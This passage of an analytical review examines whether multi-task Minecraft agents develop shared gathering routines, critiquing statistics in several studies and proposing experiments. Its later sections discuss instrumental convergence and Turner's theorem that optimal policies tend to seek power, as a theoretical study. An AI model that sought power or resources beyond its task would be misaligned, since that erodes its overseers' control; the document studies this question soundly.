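| Fight a zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 27.1 ± 2.7 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 6.5 ± 1.2 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Find a nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 99.1 ± 0.4 |
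| Find an ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 95.1 ± 1.5 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 85.8 ± 1.2 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 96.5 ± 0.8 |

Six success rates rose, four fell and two stayed about the same. Fan and colleagues conclude that some tasks helped each other and others interfered. The average rose from 46.5% to 60.1%, but their t-test gave p = 0.37, so they don't consider the difference significant. They describe the test as paired, but that value matches an unpaired test. Pairing the published averages by task gives p ≈ 0.18, which is still too high to establish a difference.

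The bigger problem is that the new agent differed from the original agents in how it learned as well as in how many tasks it learned. Two of the three original agents had probably learned to milk a cow well, while the third had not. If the copied episodes came from all three, most would show one of the two good agents. An agent that copied them could reach about 90% even if it learned no other task. The portal and ocean results varied similarly among the original agents, and the new agent again did about as well as the best of them probably had.

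Copying could also explain the jump in shearing, because the new agent copied only successful episodes. It succeeded 73.5% of the time, whereas the published spread means that none of the original agents can have succeeded more than about 25% of the time.

The hunting results are more suggestive. The original agents were ten times as successful with cows as with sheep, while the new agent's rates were 46.8% and 27.0%. The new agent may have hunted both animals in the same way, or it may simply have copied similar numbers of cow and sheep hunts. Fan and colleagues could have checked by training three more agents, each copying the successful episodes from one group of tasks. Any remaining difference between those agents and the new one would have come from combining the groups.

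### Hunting pigs and harvesting string

Fan and colleagues then tested the twelve-task agent on two new tasks without further training, before fine-tuning it on each one with MineCLIP's reward. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch with the same reward, image encoder and number of game steps (about 5% of the total samples).

| New task | No further training | After fine-tuning | From scratch |
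|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a pig | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 46.0 ± 15.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Harvest spider string | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 36.5 ± 16.9 | 12.5 ± 12.7 |

This is the best evidence of transfer from an agent trained with MineCLIP. The advantage is fairly clear for pigs (p ≈ 0.05 in a t-test between the last two columns) but could be chance for string (p ≈ 0.2).

Fan and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned transferable knowledge about hunting and resource collection. The claim about hunting is reasonable, since hunting a pig is much like hunting a cow. The claim about resource collection goes further than the tasks support. Spiders drop string when they die, and the agent had already learned to fight spiders, so the only new step was picking up the string. Neither task required the agent to choose a tool, mine anything or collect a material for later use.

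The results before fine-tuning are also evidence against a general routine. The agent won 72.1% of its spider fights when prompted to fight, but obtained string in only 1.6% of episodes when prompted to get string. It may not have connected the new prompt with a skill it already had, or it may have killed the spiders without picking up the string they dropped. For pigs, the earlier training may even have hurt performance. Pigs stood near the agent in the animal tasks, where acting on the wrong animal counted as a failure, so the agent had practised leaving them alone.

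It is also unclear which part of the earlier training helped. Researchers could fine-tune two agents to hunt pigs after equal amounts of earlier training, one with animals and monsters and the other on the four creative tasks. If both learned equally fast, the benefit would come from general skills such as walking and holding the camera steady. If the first agent learned much faster, it would be reusing something more specific.

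### Milk and wool from bare hands

How much two tasks have in common depends on what the agent starts with. A player with nothing must make a bucket (three iron ingots) to get milk, or shears (two ingots) to get wool by shearing. The two projects follow the same route almost to the end:

1. Chop logs and turn them into planks, sticks and a crafting table.
2. Make a wooden pickaxe and mine cobblestone with it.
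3. Make a stone pickaxe and a furnace.
4. Mine iron ore and smelt it into ingots.
5. Make the bucket or the shears, find the animal and use the tool on it.

Each log gives four planks. The crafting table takes four planks, the wooden pickaxe three, and the sticks for both pickaxes two. That makes nine planks, so three logs are enough, with three planks left over. Burning the leftover planks in the furnace smelts up to four pieces of ore. The stone pickaxe takes three cobblestone and the furnace eight.

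| Blocks to collect | Milk | Wool by shearing | Both, with one set of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 20 |

On this plan, the bucket requires everything the shears do, plus one more piece of ore. A player who already has a bucket and shears can skip the whole route. The two tasks then share only the last few seconds of play, in which the player finds an animal, walks up to it and clicks. Fan and colleagues supplied both tools, so their agents had no opportunity to learn the longer shared route.

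Even when the agent starts with no items, the overlap in gathering disappears if it kills the sheep instead of shearing it. A sheep drops one block of wool when it dies, and a player can kill it without a tool. If the task is to get one block of wool and the success test only counts wool, the quickest solution requires no wood, stone or iron. Shears become more worthwhile when the task requires a lot of wool, because each shearing gives up to three blocks and the sheep regrows its fleece.

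An agent can also skip steps by luck. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that a version of VPT trained only by imitation never made a pickaxe but still obtained a little iron, for instance from chests it came across. An agent's final inventory is therefore poor evidence of the routine it used.

### Training on many tasks with the game's own reward

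Agents trained on far more tasks than Fan and colleagues used should be more likely to share routines. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, trained one agent on about 100,000 automatically generated Minecraft tasks. Each task was to approach, break or use an object, or to hunt an animal with a sword or a bow. The agent received a picture of the scene from another viewpoint, with the target marked, instead of a written prompt. The simulator gave a reward only for success.

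The average success rate rose from 7% to 28%, and all five skills improved together. Success at archery rose from less than 1% to 28%. The agent had already learned from recordings of human play, and agents without that training failed.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence of sharing than five skills improving at the same time, which could happen without any sharing. Cai and colleagues trained one agent to break blocks about 60 blocks away, and another on an equal mix of targets 20, 40 and 60 blocks away. The second agent improved more, although only a third of its practice was at the longest distance. Practice on nearby targets apparently helped it reach distant ones.

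The trained agent could also steer a small robot car. In a test where a cardboard box hid the target ball, the car reached the ball in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 3 of 12 before reinforcement learning. The ability to find the way to a marked object, the first half of a gathering routine, seems to have carried over. The agent always started with the tools it needed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would learn to collect one material in order to get another.

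He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to new tasks more broadly in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, too, first learned from recorded play. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 30 tasks, again rewarding only success, and tested it on more than 800.

| Type of task | Success on practised tasks | Success on new tasks |
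|---|---|---|
| Mine blocks | 70.7% | 40.0% |
| Kill creatures | 52.1% | 28.4% |
| Craft items | 83.7% | 78.8% |

Crafting carried over almost completely, perhaps because every recipe uses the same few menus. Mining carried over less well, possibly because a new block may need a different tool or a search in a different place. The new mining tasks may also be harder than the ten the agent practised. Success rates on the same tasks before reinforcement learning would help distinguish between these explanations.

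The mining results were also uneven. The agent from He and colleagues had a higher average success rate than OpenHA, an earlier Minecraft agent (40.0% compared with 30.1%). But it completed only 45.2% of the mining tasks at least once, while OpenHA completed 67.3%. This would fit an agent whose routines work very well for some blocks and not at all for others.

### Sharing by design

In some systems, the designers decide which routines the agent will reuse. Dreamer 4, an agent built by Hafner and colleagues, learned twenty tasks with a single network, each a step towards a diamond. Five involve mining, and the rest involve crafting, placing, opening or using the necessary equipment.

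Dreamer 4's reward is also learned, but from different data than MineCLIP's. The recordings of human play include a record of in-game events, such as a player mining a log. Hafner and colleagues turned these events into sparse rewards and trained part of the network to predict them. The agent then practised inside a world model, a network that generates what would appear on screen after each action, and received the predicted rewards there. It didn't play the real game until the final test.

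In that test, the agent followed a fixed list of prompts that began with ten logs and twenty planks. The prompt to mine cobblestone appears twice, for the stone pickaxe and the furnace, and the prompt to make a crafting table appears three times. The agent therefore used the same routines for different purposes, but the researchers decided when to use each one. It obtained logs in 99.1% of hour-long games, a stone pickaxe in 90.1%, an iron pickaxe in 29.0% and a diamond in 0.7%. Since all twenty tasks belong to one project, these figures can't show whether learning that project would help with another.

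Plan4MC, an older system, divides the work more explicitly. In *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained one policy to find all targets and separate policies to act on them. One part of the finding policy chooses where to go next and earns rewards for covering new ground, while another part walks there. When the target comes within range of the simulated laser sensor, the agent approaches it and a policy for that resource takes over. Yuan and colleagues trained the resource policies with MineCLIP's reward, a success reward and self-imitation.

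Plan4MC decides what to gather using a graph of recipes that ChatGPT wrote in advance. A search program works backwards from the final item to the materials the agent still lacks. The table gives average success rates on 40 tasks, with and without the finding policy.

| Tasks that begin with | With the finding policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees | 41.7% | 18.7% |
| Mining stone | 29.3% | 9.7% |
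| Mining iron ore | 26.7% | 24.3% |
| Finding animals | 32.0% | 17.0% |

The shared finding policy helped a lot with trees, stone and animals but hardly at all with iron ore. That may be because Yuan and colleagues designed it to search only the surface, whereas ore is mostly underground. Their results show that a shared routine can be useful, but not that agents develop one on their own.

### Four agents and their shared code

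The four Gemini 4 agents that defeated the Ender Dragon in 2026 were freer to organise their own gathering. Faldor and colleagues gave them one paragraph about the game, which stated the goal and left them to divide the work. The agents relied on what the model had learned about Minecraft from its general training data rather than on a video reward.

Ten minutes in, one agent proposed roles in the chat, and another replied within a minute with a different plan. They soon agreed on roles. Some agents collected food and diamonds, one smelted iron and made tools, and another prepared the portal to the Nether. Within two hours they had iron tools, diamonds and a working portal.

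These agents shared routines as program code, which makes the sharing easier to see than it would be in a neural network. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the crafting commands and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, and all four agents used it.

However, all four agents were copies of the same model with the same goal, and Faldor and colleagues describe only one run. The run shows that such agents can divide up the gathering for one project. To find out whether they would gather the same materials for different projects, researchers would need to run them with many different goals.

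### Four explanations for a common routine

If agents with many different goals all started by chopping trees, the simplest explanation would be the game's recipes. A player can't make a wooden pickaxe without wood, so an agent that succeeds at a task further up the tech tree will usually have collected some. This would be true even if each agent had learned its task separately.

Agents could also learn the habit from people. Many Minecraft agents, including VPT and Dreamer 4, learn from recordings in which players usually start by chopping down a tree. The habit can persist even when it serves no purpose. For example, VPT once threw away the logs it already had and went to look for trees.

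A third possibility is an error in the reward model that affects every prompt. If MineCLIP scored any footage of trees too highly, it could draw agents towards trees whatever their task. DIRECT compares the clip's score for the task's prompt with its scores for the other (negative) prompts, so the error cancels out if a tree on the screen raises all the scores by the same amount. The error would remain in a reward based on the raw similarity score, such as DECKARD's, and could remain in DIRECT if it raised the scores for the tasks' own prompts more than those for the negative prompts.

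The last explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, because these are useful for most goals. In Minecraft this overlaps with the first explanation, since wood is so useful largely because of the recipes. But the thesis would also cover goals that have no recipe, such as surviving for a long time, if collecting wood and food made success more likely.

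### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues gave part of this thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions R:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

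The 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* restates the two main results. First, if the futures available from state A include a copy of those available from state B, then A has at least as much power as B under most reward functions. Second, if two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can reach only through those actions, and one region contains a copy of the other, then entering the larger region tends to be optimal.

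The proof relies on symmetry. Every reward function that favours the smaller region has a counterpart that favours the larger one, made by swapping the rewards of the smaller region's states with those of the matching states in the larger region. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), compares these rearranged functions to voters.

In an invented game, a player with a few logs can either burn them, which leads only to a campfire, or make a pickaxe, which can lead to a stone tower, a coal heap or an iron statue. All four endings are permanent and take equally long to reach. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the endings, and in 18 of them the ending with the highest reward requires the pickaxe. An optimal player would therefore make the pickaxe for three quarters of these reward functions.

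"Most" here refers to a count that weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally. The theorem doesn't show that people are likely to choose such goals. It also doesn't predict hoarding, because an optimal agent with a known goal gathers only what helps achieve it.

### Why Minecraft agents are a weak test

The original theorem concerns optimal policies, and the Minecraft agents are far from optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorem in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers whose objectives can be changed. But it notes Turner's argument that trained policies do not necessarily optimise their reward. An agent that gathers wood may be repeating behaviour that training reinforced, even if it is not the best way to earn reward.

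Minecraft doesn't fit the theorem's conditions neatly either. The result about actions requires that an agent that walks past a tree have no other way to reach the states that wood opens up, but in Minecraft it can usually come back later. Making a pickaxe also uses up planks that could have gone into a wall, so the futures of a player with a pickaxe may not contain an exact copy of the futures of a player who kept the planks.

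The choice of tasks further weakens the evidence. More than half of MineDojo's programmatic tasks require the agent to harvest something, so frequent gathering across the suite would partly reflect what its designers asked for. In the MineCLIP experiments, the agents had ready-made tools, short episodes and no way to craft, so even an optimal agent would have had little reason to build up resources, and its failure to do so would not count against the theorem.

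### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could change the recipes so that a pickaxe requires sand instead of wood, then retrain the agents. They could also supply every tool at the start, or replace the reward model and keep the tasks the same. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation alone accounts for the tree-chopping.

| Explanation | Pickaxes require sand | All tools supplied | New reward model |
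|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Agents collect sand | Agents stop gathering wood for tools | No change |
| Human habits | Agents still start with trees | Agents still start with trees | No change if the habit is in the policy |
| Errors common to all prompts | Agents still go to trees | Agents still go to trees | The routine changes |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents collect whatever is now most useful | Agents gather only if it still helps | No change |

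Human habits and reward errors are hard to tell apart because MineCLIP learned from human footage, so an agent could pick up a human habit from the reward even if its policy started from scratch. Researchers could separate the two causes by training four sets of agents, combining two starting policies (untrained, or trained on human play) with two rewards (MineCLIP's, or one from the game's code). If only the agents that started from human play chopped unnecessary trees, and they did so under both rewards, the habit would come from imitation. If only the agents trained on MineCLIP's reward did so, the habit would come from the reward. MineCLIP's scores for footage of trees could then show whether the error affects every prompt.

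Separating the recipes from instrumental convergence requires a different test. Researchers could hide the goal for the first ten minutes of each game, then draw it at random from a large set. No recipe applies during those ten minutes, but an agent that has learned to prepare should collect materials that many of the goals require. If researchers made wood useless for most of the goals, the agent should collect less of it. To avoid a set of goals that favours gathering, they could choose some at random from the states that the game can reach, rather than using only tasks that people have written.

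None of these tests would show whether the agent has a single internal routine for all its tasks. To find out, researchers would have to intervene in the network, for example by suppressing the activity that accompanies walking up to a tree in one task and measuring the effect on others. They would also need to suppress other activity of similar strength as a control, since almost any large disturbance could make an agent worse at everything. And they would need many more than three seeds, because agents trained in the same way may organise their skills differently.
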